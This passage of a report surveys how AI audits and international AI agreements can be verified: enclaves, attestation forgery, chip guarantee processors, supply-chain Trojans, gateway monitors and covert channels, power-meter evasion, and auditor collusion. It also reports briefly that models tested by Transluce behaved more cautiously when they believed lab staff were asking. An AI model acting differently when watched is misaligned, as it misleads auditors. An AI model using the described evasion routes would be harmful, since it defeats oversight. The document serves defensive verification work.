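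When a customer later uses the model, the model runs in another enclave, which compares its hash with the published record and stops if they differ. Each answer comes with an attestation that ties it to the customer's question, the model and the audit score. If the model gives a harmful answer despite a good score, the customer can take this attestation to the regulator. The system closes the deployment integrity gap described by Scaramuzza and colleagues, but it requires the lab to serve every customer from an enclave.

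The prototype used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. These enclaves did not support graphics chips, so the model ran on ordinary processors. To make it fit in memory, Schnabl and colleagues compressed the weights to four bits each. They ran 500 questions from each of three tests: general knowledge (MMLU), summarizing articles, and responding to toxic prompts.

| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Correct on MMLU |
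|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 processor cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 processor cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| No enclave, graphics chip, less compressed model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave itself reduced the speed by only about 10%, but it doubled the cost because the machine needed extra cores to run the host's software alongside the enclave. Most of the slowdown came from not using a graphics chip, which was about 110 times as fast. In their summary, Schnabl and colleagues give the cost as 21.7 times that of a graphics chip, but this ratio matches the processor without an enclave. In their table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the graphics chip. It still produced a token roughly 300 times as fast as the three-server MPC system did with models of similar size.

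The enclave had no clear effect on accuracy, since chance could explain the differences among the three runs of the compressed model. Compression may have mattered more. With a pass mark of 55%, the compressed model would have failed and the less compressed one would have passed. Schnabl and colleagues let the lab compress its model inside an enclave, which certifies that the small version came from the large one. An auditor still has to decide whether the small version's score is a fair substitute for the large one's.

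Amazon both hosted the machines and made the security hardware. The design would also work with Intel's or AMD's enclaves, which would separate the two roles.

| | 2024 trial | AVERI's test of Gemini | Attestable Audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | Anthropic | Google | None; public model |
| Evaluator | UK AI Safety Institute | AVERI | None; public tests |
| Host | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
| Maker of the security hardware | AMD and NVIDIA | Intel and NVIDIA | Amazon |
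| Who vouched for the enclave | Microsoft and NVIDIA | Google | Amazon |
| Who could have defeated it alone | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |

### Looking inside a model with 744 billion parameters

Newer hardware has removed most of the limits on model size. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a trial by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank. Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, a public model with about 744 billion parameters, in an enclave with eight NVIDIA H200 chips. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, which supplied the enclave, so they have an interest in a good result.

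Pour Demain's design lets an auditor question the model and also study its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. The auditor can record these numbers and change them to see how the model's behavior changes. This can reveal problems that do not show up in the model's answers. The enclave made this work 33% to 38% slower, compared with 5% to 7% for ordinary use.

The difference arises because the machine has to encrypt the messages between the processor and the graphics chip. The graphics chip itself computes at full speed inside an enclave. Normally, the software records the hundreds of operations needed for a token and replays them with one instruction. The tool that copies the activations does not work with these recordings, so the processor has to send the instructions one by one. In one comparison, a run took 0.445 seconds with ordinary software, 1.567 seconds with the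 tool and 2.168 seconds with the tool in an enclave. The tool therefore added about 1.1 seconds, and the enclave another 0.6. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest leaving the recording on for layers that the auditor does not need to see.

Access to activations also makes it easier for an evaluator to steal the weights. Suppose part of a layer multiplies two inputs by the weights 42 and 10 and adds the results. If an evaluator sees that the inputs 1 and 0 produce 42, and that 0 and 1 produce 10, they know both weights. Recovering the weights of a unit with 6,000 inputs would take about 6,000 suitable examples. Pour Demain's design therefore restricts and monitors what leaves the enclave. If those controls fail, the evaluator can take weights without help from the host or the chip maker.

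### Hosts with physical access

In 2025, researchers with physical access to servers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract attestation keys from Intel and AMD enclaves. According to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*, such keys also undermine the attestation of NVIDIA's graphics chips.

A host has physical access to its own machines, so it may not need the chip maker's help. With a stolen key, it could sign a false attestation, read the weights and the questions, and return a false score. The entry "host and chip maker" in the table of breaking coalitions would then become "host". For a company willing to tamper with its own machines, the 2025 result contradicts the 2026 claim by Trask and colleagues that a cloud company could not recover the data even by physically inspecting the memory.

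The party that rents the machine may also become a threat. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) points out that an ordinary attestation does not show where a machine is. In Trask and colleagues' procedure, either the lab or the evaluator can launch the enclave, and whichever does so is supposed to gain no extra power except to switch it off. But with a stolen key, that party could pass off its own machine as a protected one in a well-known cloud and read whatever the other side sent.

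The chip makers replied that they had never promised to prevent this. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a notice named after the attack, still treats such physical attacks as outside the scope of Intel's protections. The affected processors include fourth-generation Xeons, which Google uses in the type of machine used to test Gemini. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also calls physical attacks out of scope and announces no plans for a fix.

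Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) objects that physical access is exactly what enclaves are supposed to protect against. The makers' decision to exclude physical attacks is reasonable for a customer who trusts a cloud company but worries about remote hackers. It is much harder to accept for an AI test, where the enclave is meant to protect secrets from the machine's owner. Tampering with a server takes planning and probably more than one employee, though, so the risk of exposure may still deter a large cloud company.

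### Later fixes

*Proof of Cloud* proposes adding a second signature from hardware controlled by the data center's owner, to show that the enclave is running in a known building. Google already offers a simpler check. According to the blockchain research company Flashbots, Google publishes a registry of its machines that support TDX, so someone who receives an attestation can look up the machine's identity number and see whether the machine belongs to Google. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* adds that Intel has announced a similar service called Platform Ownership Endorsement.

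These checks make it harder for an outsider to pass off its own machine as part of a reputable cloud, but they do not protect against the cloud company itself. *Proof of Cloud* treats the data center's owner as a disinterested third party that would not risk its reputation by tampering with its machines. Google, however, had a stake in the Gemini tests. AVERI could have used the registry to confirm that its questions were going to a Google machine, but Google was the company it wanted to hide them from.

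Chipmakers do sometimes fix flaws they consider out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a different attack that requires physical access, and AMD began releasing updates for it in December 2025. An evaluator can benefit from such updates by refusing any machine with older firmware.

According to Tom's Hardware, researchers reported in 2026 that a malicious host could read protected memory on AMD servers and forge attestations without physical access. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds to separate research claiming that a cloud host can infer some of the data inside TDX enclaves. Intel says that programmers can prevent this by following its guidelines for software inside the enclave. An evaluator would need to see the lab's code to check that it follows them, and AVERI could see only part of it.

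While such attacks remain possible, the lab and the evaluator have to choose the host almost as carefully as they would without an enclave. If the lab owns the host, the questions are at risk, and if the evaluator owns it, the weights are. An outside host could take both, though it may have less use for them. Evaluators can replace leaked questions, but a lab cannot make stolen weights secret again, so labs will probably insist on hosting the test themselves. Evaluators would then be wise to use each set of questions only once.

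## Chips and monitoring devices shared by rival states

An enclave protects secrets only if the host and the chip maker do not collude. Two companies with separate owners and customers may have good reasons not to. But suppose China wants to check an American lab's claim about a model that runs on American chips in an American data center. The lab, the host and the chip maker are all subject to the American government, which may be able to order them to cooperate. The chip maker could then certify an ordinary machine as an enclave, and China would receive a correctly signed attestation for a test that never took place. The United States would have the same problem with a Chinese lab that used Chinese chips. If the Chinese lab used American chips, it would have to worry that the chips might leak its weights.

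In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) plan for the possibility that a government will coordinate the chip's designer, its manufacturer, the cloud company and the user against the state checking compliance. Hardware security usually relies on trusting at least some of these parties.

Existing chips are also too weak to withstand an adversary with a state's resources. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's enclaves and related security features. One expert told them that researchers had broken every hardware security module, a device built to guard cryptographic keys, that they had obtained. A software update usually cannot fix a flaw in the silicon, and replacing four million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. States might therefore do better to use separate devices dedicated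 to verification.

### A second chip in a sealed box

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes to seal each AI chip in an enclosure with a simpler chip, the guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through this processor, which can count operations, encrypt data and sign statements about the work. A data center with 50,000 guarantee processors could combine their records and issue a single signed statement that a training run stayed below an agreed limit, without revealing the exact total or relying on an inspector to see everything and report only the conclusion.

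If someone tries to open the enclosure, sensors trigger a circuit that erases the signing key. States could also have the circuit blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the AI chip. The circuit is separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

Both states have to accept the chip's design. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider adapting an existing security chip, but note that companies built most of these to resist less dangerous adversaries. Publishing the design helps, but its author may have planted a weakness too subtle for reviewers to notice. Some experts suspect that the US National Security Agency did this with Dual_EC_DRBG, a standard for generating random numbers. If the states design the chip together from scratch, each can ask for the reason behind every choice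 and reject those without a good one.

Two states that cannot work together could each supply a guarantee processor built to the same specification. All data would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A backdoor in one processor could then falsify a statement only if the other had a matching backdoor. Third countries could rely on the device as long as they believed that the two states would not collude. But either state could shut down the other's chips by making its own processor give a different output, so the design protects correctness but not availability. The device also needs an enclosure that both states trust, which might mean one box inside another.

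Each bloc could instead build the enclosures for the other's chips, since it would want those enclosures to be as hard to open as possible. Aarne and Petrie advise against swapping guarantee processors in this way, because a bloc could hide a flaw in them that let it restrict its rival's chips.

None of this is ready to use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no working prototypes of such on-chip controls, and cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years to deploy them widely. It also warns that the guarantee processor is a single point of failure. No enclosure is likely to resist a determined state forever, so the paper recommends aiming for tamper evidence, so that inspectors can tell when someone has broken in. Tamper evidence may deter a state from running forbidden training, but a state that has already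 copied a rival's weights keeps them even if inspectors discover the break-in.

### Updates that need several signatures

The guarantee processor's firmware needs updating when someone finds a flaw or the treaty's rules change. Normally a chip's designer alone signs updates. A government that controlled the designer could therefore wait until inspectors had approved the processor and then rewrite its firmware.

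*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes letting the parties decide who must approve updates to the processor, from the chip's owner alone to a quorum of states. With a quorum, the processor would install an update only if enough states had signed it. The processor could also block the AI chip unless new updates arrived at regular intervals, such as every three months, so that an owner couldn't keep using an old version with a known weakness.

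Suppose five states hold one signing key each.

| Signatures required | States needed to force through a harmful update | States needed to block all updates |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

Requiring more signatures makes a harmful update less likely but also makes updates easier to block. The chips stop working without updates, so a state with a veto could threaten to shut down every chip under the treaty, including its own. Aarne and Petrie's remedies include letting old updates last longer during a dispute and falling back on a basic set of rules that everyone accepted at the start.

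Who holds the keys matters more than how many there are. If three of the five states are allies, a three-of-five rule gives them full control over updates. Two rivals would each want a rule that blocks any update they haven't signed. But requiring its signature gives a state little protection if it signs whatever the designer sends without studying the code.

### From the design to the finished chip

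Even if the design has no backdoors and the update keys are shared, the chip that arrives at the data center may not match the design, because someone can tamper with it at several points along the way.

| Stage | What a corrupted party could do | Why inspectors might miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Hide a weakness in the plans | Every chip matches the plans |
| Fabrication | Add or alter circuits | The change may have no effect until a rare input arrives |
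| Packaging | Put a different piece of silicon in the package | Inspectors may have approved the original piece |
| Loading of keys | Keep a copy of the private key | Copying leaves no mark on the chip |
| Firmware | Sign a harmful update | The update may arrive after the inspection |

Some of these attacks need or benefit from a partner. A factory that adds a circuit is less likely to be caught if a tester agrees to overlook it. A person who copies the private keys can forge statements, but needs the host to deliver them in place of the real ones. Others need only one party, such as a designer whose backdoor escapes review.

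In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) review the available defenses and conclude that none is sufficient alone. They recommend combining several, with the strictest checks for the most critical chips, and suggest that neutral organizations carry out the verification.

Monitoring the factories is practical because there are so few. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. A state that distrusts one of these companies has few alternatives for the AI chip, but each bloc could probably make its own guarantee processor, which is much simpler.

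Secretly changing a chip would normally involve many people. An expert with manufacturing experience told Baker and colleagues that altering an existing design requires several approvals and leaves a paper trail. These controls protect well against a rogue employee but less well against a government that gives orders to the whole company, although involving more people still raises the chance that someone will talk.

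### How NIST scores a conspiracy

*Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, a NIST white paper by Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues (2025), offers a way to compare possible conspiracies. It divides a chip's life into eight stages: concept, design, integration (combining circuits from different suppliers), manufacturing, testing, provisioning (loading keys and other data), use and end of life.

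An analyst first chooses a threat and identifies the stages at which someone could carry it out. If corrupted parties at all these stages collude, the threat scores 10 on a scale from 0 to 10. The analyst then removes one party at a time and judges how much less severe the threat becomes.

One of NIST's examples is a hardware Trojan, a hidden circuit that stays inactive until it receives a rare input. A chip's designer, integrator or manufacturer can insert one. The score is 10 if all three collude, 8 without the manufacturer and 6 without the designer. Designers are the most dangerous because they know the chip well enough to choose a trigger that ordinary tests are unlikely to hit. A manufacturer has to fit extra circuits into a finished layout, where they are easier to spot. Rekhi and colleagues rank the integrator between the two, so a designer and manufacturer without the integrator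 should score between 6 and 8.

These scores only rank conspiracies by severity. A score of 8 does not mean an 80% chance of success, and it is not necessarily a third worse than a score of 6. The scores also do not measure how likely the companies are to collude. If one government can direct all three companies, its rival should start from a score of 10 even if they have different owners.

The score can still help two states decide which stage to control jointly. Securing the design would reduce it from 10 to 6, while securing the factory would reduce it only to 8, which supports designing the guarantee processor together. But an open design would also give the manufacturer much of the knowledge that makes a designer dangerous, so the remaining threat might be worse than a score of 6 suggests. A corrupt tester would increase the threat further, and Rekhi and colleagues leave testers out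 of the Trojan score even though they call testing a critical stage.

Which stage matters most also depends on the threat. Nobody can add a circuit during provisioning, so that stage doesn't matter in the Trojan example. In NIST's other example, a secret key protects a chip's design from theft, and whoever loads the key can reveal the design without help. Provisioning would probably also be important for forged attestations, since someone who copied a guarantee processor's key could sign anything in its name.

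### Taking sample chips apart

Inspectors can compare a finished chip with its design by stripping off its layers one at a time and photographing each with an electron microscope. Modern chips have up to 100 layers, so this is slow. Baker and colleagues suggest using a separate copy of the chip for each layer, which saves time but destroys more chips.

*Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a discussion on Flashbots' forum, draws on a test of this method by Endres Puschner and colleagues, who found 37 of 40 deliberate changes in four generations of chips. The three they missed were all in the chip with the smallest features, and the features on current AI chips are much smaller. They consider X-ray scanning more promising for the future. It would leave the chip intact, so inspectors could eventually check every guarantee processor instead of a sample.

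Until then, only chips that nobody has taken apart go into service. Aarne and Petrie suggest destroying a sample of about one device in a thousand. If a factory tampered with 1,000 devices, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one. If it tampered with 10,000, the sample would almost certainly include one. Sampling therefore works well against a state that needs thousands of altered chips for a secret training run.

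Sampling works badly against theft, because a single altered device could be enough to leak a model. Aarne and Petrie would distribute devices at random so that an attacker could not buy up a bad batch, but a bad device could still reach the spy's target by chance. Suppose a factory makes a million devices, 30 of them bad, and a rival's lab receives 100,000. The lab has about a 96% chance of getting at least one bad device, but the sample has only a 3% chance of including one. The spy would still need a way to get the data out of the lab, so guarding the data center's connections may be more useful than destroying more chips.

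Inspectors with microscopes also can't find a weakness that is part of the approved design. Even some changes made at the factory are hard to see. In 2013, Georg Becker and colleagues showed that a manufacturer could weaken a random number generator by altering the chemical treatment of the silicon, without changing the shape of any circuit. The generator still passed standard statistical tests. Another team later showed that inspectors can see such changes with a microscope if they examine the right layer.

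Like random checks of a lab's records, sampling also fails if an inspector reveals the selection in advance.

### The Secure Gateway Device

The AI chips now in use have no guarantee processors, so a treaty signed soon would need equipment that states can add to existing data centers. Cankaya and colleagues designed the Secure Gateway Device for this purpose. It sits on every link between a data center and the outside world and gives the verifier hashes of all the data that passes through. The prover keeps the data. The verifier can later pick hashes at random, and the prover must submit the matching data to a secure facility for checking. A lab could still run a secret job, but it would struggle to get the results out without leaving a record.

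Each side has a reason to distrust a device built by the other. The verifier wants to compute the hashes on its own processor so that the prover can't forge them. But that device has to process the prover's traffic, often unencrypted, and the prover needs to know that only the hashes reach the verifier.

Cankaya and colleagues solve this with passive optical splitters, which divide the light from one fiber between two and contain no chips or software. One splitter sits on the fiber that carries the hashes, so the prover receives the same light as the verifier. The prover computes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic and checks that they match the ones the verifier receives. Another component lets light travel in only one direction, which prevents the prover from interfering with the verifier's copy.

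The verifier's processor could also send a message through the timing of the hashes, so the prover adds a device that releases them on a regular schedule. The verifier uses a splitter behind that device to check that the hashes have not changed.

The prover's own traffic needs similar treatment, because a lab could hide the results of a secret job in details that the hashes do not cover. Part of the gateway, called the warden, therefore fills unused space in each packet with zeros and sends packets at fixed times. Some other fields have to be unpredictable. For example, each internet connection starts counting its data from a random number, which makes the connection harder to hijack. Whoever picks these numbers could encode hidden messages in them.

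The two sides choose the warden's random numbers with a joint coin flip. Suppose the prover picks the bits 1011 and the verifier picks 0110. Each publishes a commitment to its bits before either reveals them, so neither can adjust its choice to the other's. They then write a 1 wherever the bits differ and a 0 wherever they match, which gives 1101. If either side chose at random, the result is random. Each side can satisfy this one-honest assumption itself, without trusting its rival. Both then watch through splitters to check that the warden uses the agreed numbers in the agreed order.

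No processor in the gateway has to be trusted by both sides, because each side can check the parts it did not build. This avoids most of the supply-chain problems of the guarantee processor. The prover and verifier could still collude to deceive a third state, for example by agreeing to ignore a mismatch. If that state relied on the treaty, it would need its own splitter and its own right to demand data.

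### What the gateway still assumes

The gateway has to be the only way for data to leave the data center. The lab controls the building and could try to signal by radio, through the power lines or with heat. Cankaya and colleagues compare this to an insider threat, since the lab would be communicating secretly with its own machines. The states therefore need inspectors or sensors at the site, and a corrupt inspector who ignored a hidden cable could defeat the scheme.

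A lab could still leak data over the monitored links by interrupting a response at a chosen word and blaming a hardware fault. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 chips would have about 96 real failures a day, and that each fake failure could carry about 13 bits. A lab that faked no more failures than that could send about 1,200 bits a day, enough for a short text message but not for a model. The wording of the model's answers could carry far more, unless the verifier can replay the computation exactly. The gateway also does not stop anyone from sending hidden messages into the data center.

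A matching hash shows which data crossed the link, but not how the lab produced them. To check that, someone has to rerun a sample of the declared work and report the result honestly.

The gateway is still only a design. Cankaya and colleagues simulated part of it in software at about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits. They expect dedicated hardware to reach that speed, as similar devices already have, and think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months. *A System Overview for Near-Term Low-Trust AI Compute* (2026), a working draft by Cankaya, describes how the gateway could fit into a larger treaty system. Cankaya agreed with a reader that the system would fail if a government and its companies built a data center without the other side knowing, but left chip tracking to others.

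### What a power meter can miss

A secret computing job uses electricity even if its results never leave the building. The verifier can measure power draw with a meter on the supply cable, without relying on any chip or software that the prover controls. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much secret work a prover could hide from such a meter.

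The main difficulty is that the energy needed for one operation varies widely. On NVIDIA's A100 chip, Kimpson and colleagues measured 0.8 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation for calculations with 8-bit zeros and 19.5 for the most energy-intensive calculations with 32-bit numbers. An operator can do its declared work with low-energy operations, let the verifier think the work took more energy, and use the difference for other work.

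Suppose the verifier knows that the declared work used 16-bit numbers. Each operation then uses between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, so the operator can save up to 1.09 picojoules per operation. The secret operations that use the least energy need about 0.51 picojoules, so each declared operation can free enough energy for about two secret ones. The verifier also doesn't know exactly how much power the chip uses when idle, so the operator could hide still more work. In the worst case, a chip that spends 42% of its time on declared work could hide secret work equal to 1.16 times its full capacity for 16-bit operations. The secret work can exceed that capacity because it uses 8-bit numbers, which the chip can process twice as fast.

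This is an upper limit, and a real cheater might not be able to reach it. But Kimpson and colleagues also ran a schedule that hid 41% of the chip's capacity while using no more energy than an honest run might. The limit falls as the verifier learns or assumes more.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Most secret work the meter could miss, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| The power draw and the declared number format | 1.16 |
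| Also the energy cost of the declared work, from running it again | 0.34 |
| Also that secret work costs at least as much as the AI computations tested | 0.071 |
| Also that the chip was never cold and idle | 0.059 |

Rerunning the work helps only if the verifier knows the chip's clock speed, which no available method can measure reliably enough. Otherwise, the limit stays at about 1. The third row also depends on a guess about what the cheat is doing.

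These figures assume that the meter is accurate and that the declared work took place. The limits no longer apply if a technician adjusts the meter for the prover or someone runs a cable around it. Kimpson and colleagues tested individual A100s using each chip's own energy counter. An external meter on a whole data center would also pick up cooling and other equipment, which would make secret work easier to hide. If the same shares held for 100,000 chips, the meter could miss the equivalent of 5,900 chips under the strictest assumptions and at least 41,000 under the loosest.

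A sensitive meter could be used for spying. Researchers have worked out the architecture of models from the magnetic field around a chip, so a prover might let the verifier record only total energy use. That total would be enough for Kimpson and colleagues' calculation, although they expect that detailed readings could narrow its limits.

### A cluster with two sets of guards

Both the gateway and the meter need a place where the verifier can rerun some of the prover's work. Baker and colleagues propose a small cluster that the two sides secure together. The verifier supplies and operates the computers, so it can trust their results. The prover controls the room around them, blocking radio signals with metal shielding, searching people as they leave and limiting how much data goes out. The computers can read the prover's weights, but the verifier might receive only a yes-or-no answer.

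The prover relies on its own guards to protect the weights, and the verifier relies on its own operators to get an accurate result. The verifier could still steal the weights by bribing the guards, and the prover could get a false result by recruiting one of the operators. Baker and colleagues note that the prover already accepts the risk of bribery in its own data centers.

Choosing chips is harder because the verifier may want the same type as the prover's to reproduce its results, but the prover's government may control the chip's maker. The verifier could imitate the chip on a computer it trusts. An expert warned Baker and colleagues that this could take about 10,000 times as much computing. Cankaya's exact replay avoids most of that extra computing by imitating only the chip's arithmetic, though so far it works only for running models, not training them.

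The two sides also have to agree on what a failed check means. A mismatch could come from cheating, a broken machine or a mistake in the checking software. Cankaya's draft calls for tests to identify common false alarms and a fixed procedure for investigating other mismatches. One reader objected that cheating could be mistaken for a false alarm, and that inspectors could learn to ignore such alarms. Exact replay would reduce false alarms, but judging whether a job breaks the rules may still produce some.

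Two rivals could instead ask a neutral country to run the cluster. This arrangement might be more acceptable to a prover that fears the verifier's spies, and more convincing to states outside the agreement. But the host could help the prover fake a result or help the verifier steal the weights. The rivals would be safer keeping their own guards and computers at the site, so that the host provides only the building and electricity.

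## Auditors chosen and paid by the companies they examine

Most of the schemes described so far need an auditor to write the questions, choose which records to check or approve the software in an enclave. Under a treaty, each state could send its own inspectors, but within one country the lab usually chooses the auditor, pays it and decides whether to hire it again.

An auditor in a verification scheme reviews test results and documents, interviews the lab's staff, and certifies a conclusion for people who cannot see this evidence. Anyone who can select, pay or dismiss the auditor, or control what it sees, can influence that conclusion. The lab often has all of these powers.

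A lenient auditor overlooks or plays down a problem, so that the auditor and the lab together deceive the public. An auditor can also harm the lab by leaking its secrets to someone else, such as a rival. Measures that prevent leniency can make leaks more likely.

### When a secret bargain pays

The standard economic theory of lenient supervisors began with a 1986 paper by Jean Tirole. His model has an owner, a worker and a supervisor. The supervisor sometimes finds proof that the worker's job is easier than the worker admits. The worker would lose money if the owner saw this proof, and so has a reason to bribe the supervisor to hide it. In an AI audit, the lab corresponds to the worker, the auditor to the supervisor, and a regulator or the public to the owner.

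Tirole's remedy is for the regulator to outbid the bribe. If hiding a dangerous test result is worth $50 million to a lab, the regulator would have to offer the auditor at least $50 million for revealing it. In Tirole's model, the supervisor can hide evidence but can't fake it, so the reward doesn't lead to false alarms. An auditor judging the dangers of an AI model has more room to exaggerate. Later work by Jean-Jacques Laffont and Tirole suggests reducing what the company stands to lose from a bad report instead. If a bad report led to a month's delay rather than a ban, the lab would have less reason to bribe the auditor.

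A regulator can also punish the bargain. Suppose a false report is worth G to the lab, and someone exposes it with probability p. The lab then pays a penalty L, and the auditor pays a penalty A. The lab will offer at most G − pL, its expected profit before the bribe. The auditor will accept no less than pA, its expected loss. They can agree on a price only if G − pL is greater than pA, which means that

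G > p(L + A).

To deter a lab from bribing its auditor for a false report, their combined penalty has to exceed G/p, where G is the lab's gain from the report and p is the chance of detection. With a gain of $50 million and a 5% chance of detection, the penalty has to exceed $1 billion. If it were only $500 million, with the lab paying $400 million and the auditor $100 million, the lab would offer up to $30 million for a false report, and the auditor would accept anything above $5 million.

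This calculation assumes that the lab keeps its gain after exposure. If the lab lost the gain, any penalty above $950 million would be enough. In theory the lab and the auditor could split the penalty in any way, but an auditor can't pay more than it owns. If the auditor has $20 million, the lab has to be liable for the other $980 million.

An auditor that wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient even if the two never discuss it. Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $300,000 a year from a lab and hopes to keep it as a client for ten years. An honest but unfavorable report could cost the auditor $3 million. If leniency had a 5% chance of being detected, the auditor's penalty would have to exceed $60 million for honesty to be more profitable. Investigators would find no bribe or secret agreement, because the lab offered nothing.

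Explicit bargains are harder to arrange. Laffont and David Martimort showed in 1997 how private information hinders collusion. A lab that doesn't know how much an auditor fears exposure may offer too little, or make an offer to someone who reports it. Years of working together reduce this uncertainty, which is one argument for changing auditors regularly.

### The Gujarat experiment

Some of the best evidence about paid auditors comes from factories in India. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required many of its most polluting plants to hire outside auditors to measure their pollution in three seasons and report to the state regulator. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, a firm could not examine the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for a false report. But the plants chose and paid the auditors, and hardly anyone checked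 the auditors' work. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) per audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator on 473 plants. They randomly assigned 233 plants to a new audit system and left the other 240 under the old one.

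Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees. Engineering colleges that never audited plants of this kind made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20% of the readings. These visits typically took place about ten days after the auditor's. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to these back-checks. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

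The colleges also made back-checks at some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. At those plants, 29% of audits falsely reported readings below the legal limit. Many of these readings were only just below it, presumably because much lower readings would have attracted more attention. Auditors under the new system were 23 percentage points less likely to report a false pass, a reduction of about 80%.

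About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system were also polluting less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so an honest report put these plants at the greatest risk.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Higher pay alone does not explain it either. The new fee was 21,000 rupees higher than the old average, but the researchers estimated that doing the work properly cost an extra 26,000 rupees per audit.

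The experiment changed all the parts of the scheme at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. A plant could still bribe a well-paid auditor if there were no back-checks, and without random assignment, auditors known for leniency would still attract customers. If the fee did not cover the cost of an audit, even a randomly assigned auditor would have to skip some of the work.

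The same problem probably exists in AI, because labs and evaluators face much the same incentives as the plants and their auditors did. The solution may be harder to copy, because Gujarat had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of plants, enough to make random assignment meaningful. The law also required the plants to have audits, and they probably had few secrets that an unfamiliar auditor could sell.

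Back-checks are also harder to interpret for AI models than for smoke and wastewater. A second team can repeat a test on the same version of a model, but honest teams may get different results. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes research by the nonprofit lab Transluce in which models adapted their behavior to whoever they believed was talking to them, and tended to answer more cautiously when that person seemed to work for an AI lab. The effects were small on average, but a lenient auditor could use them to explain away a mismatch with the back-check. A judgment that a lab has adequate safety procedures is even harder to repeat than a test.

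### Enron and its auditor

Reputation should discourage leniency even without back-checks, because clients have no reason to buy reports from an auditor known for false ones. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, shows the limits of this argument. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing its accounts and $27 million for other work. In November 2001 Enron admitted that it had overstated its profits since 1997 by almost $600 million, and it went bankrupt the next month. In 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing the investigation by destroying documents. The Supreme Court later overturned the verdict, but by then the firm had collapsed.

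Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (2026) uses the Enron case to show that a single fraud can destroy an auditor. Andersen's leaders surely knew this risk, but it did not keep the firm honest. Enron's $52 million in fees was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion, so leniency was a very bad deal for the firm as a whole, but the people in charge of the account saw it differently. In February 2001, Andersen partners discussed whether to drop Enron, noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year, and kept it.

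The penalty condition therefore has to hold for the individuals who sign the report as well as for their employer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) attributes failures such as Enron to auditors that get most of their revenue from a few large clients. Andersen as a whole did not depend on a few clients in this way, but a small AI evaluator easily could, and losing one lab would then hurt both the firm and its staff.

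Lenient audits may also be less likely to be detected in AI than in finance. A company that invents profits eventually runs out of cash, as Enron did. A report that was too lenient on a dangerous model might never be exposed unless the model caused a disaster.

Credit ratings are a closer comparison because a rating is a judgment about future risk. Moody's gave its highest rating to thousands of mortgage securities in 2006 and later downgraded 83% of them. Faulty models of the housing market explain part of the downgrading. But Duflo and colleagues cite research that compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake.

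### Four levels of AI audit

Brundage works at AVERI, the institute that tested Gemini with secret questions. With colleagues from about 30 organizations, Brundage proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an audit deserves. Some of these organizations, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, evaluate models and could gain from a rule requiring audits.

| Level | Duration | What the audit could miss | Estimated cost | Ready when? (January 2026 forecast) |
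|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2 | Months | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Collusion among several parties; tampered chips or monitoring equipment | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
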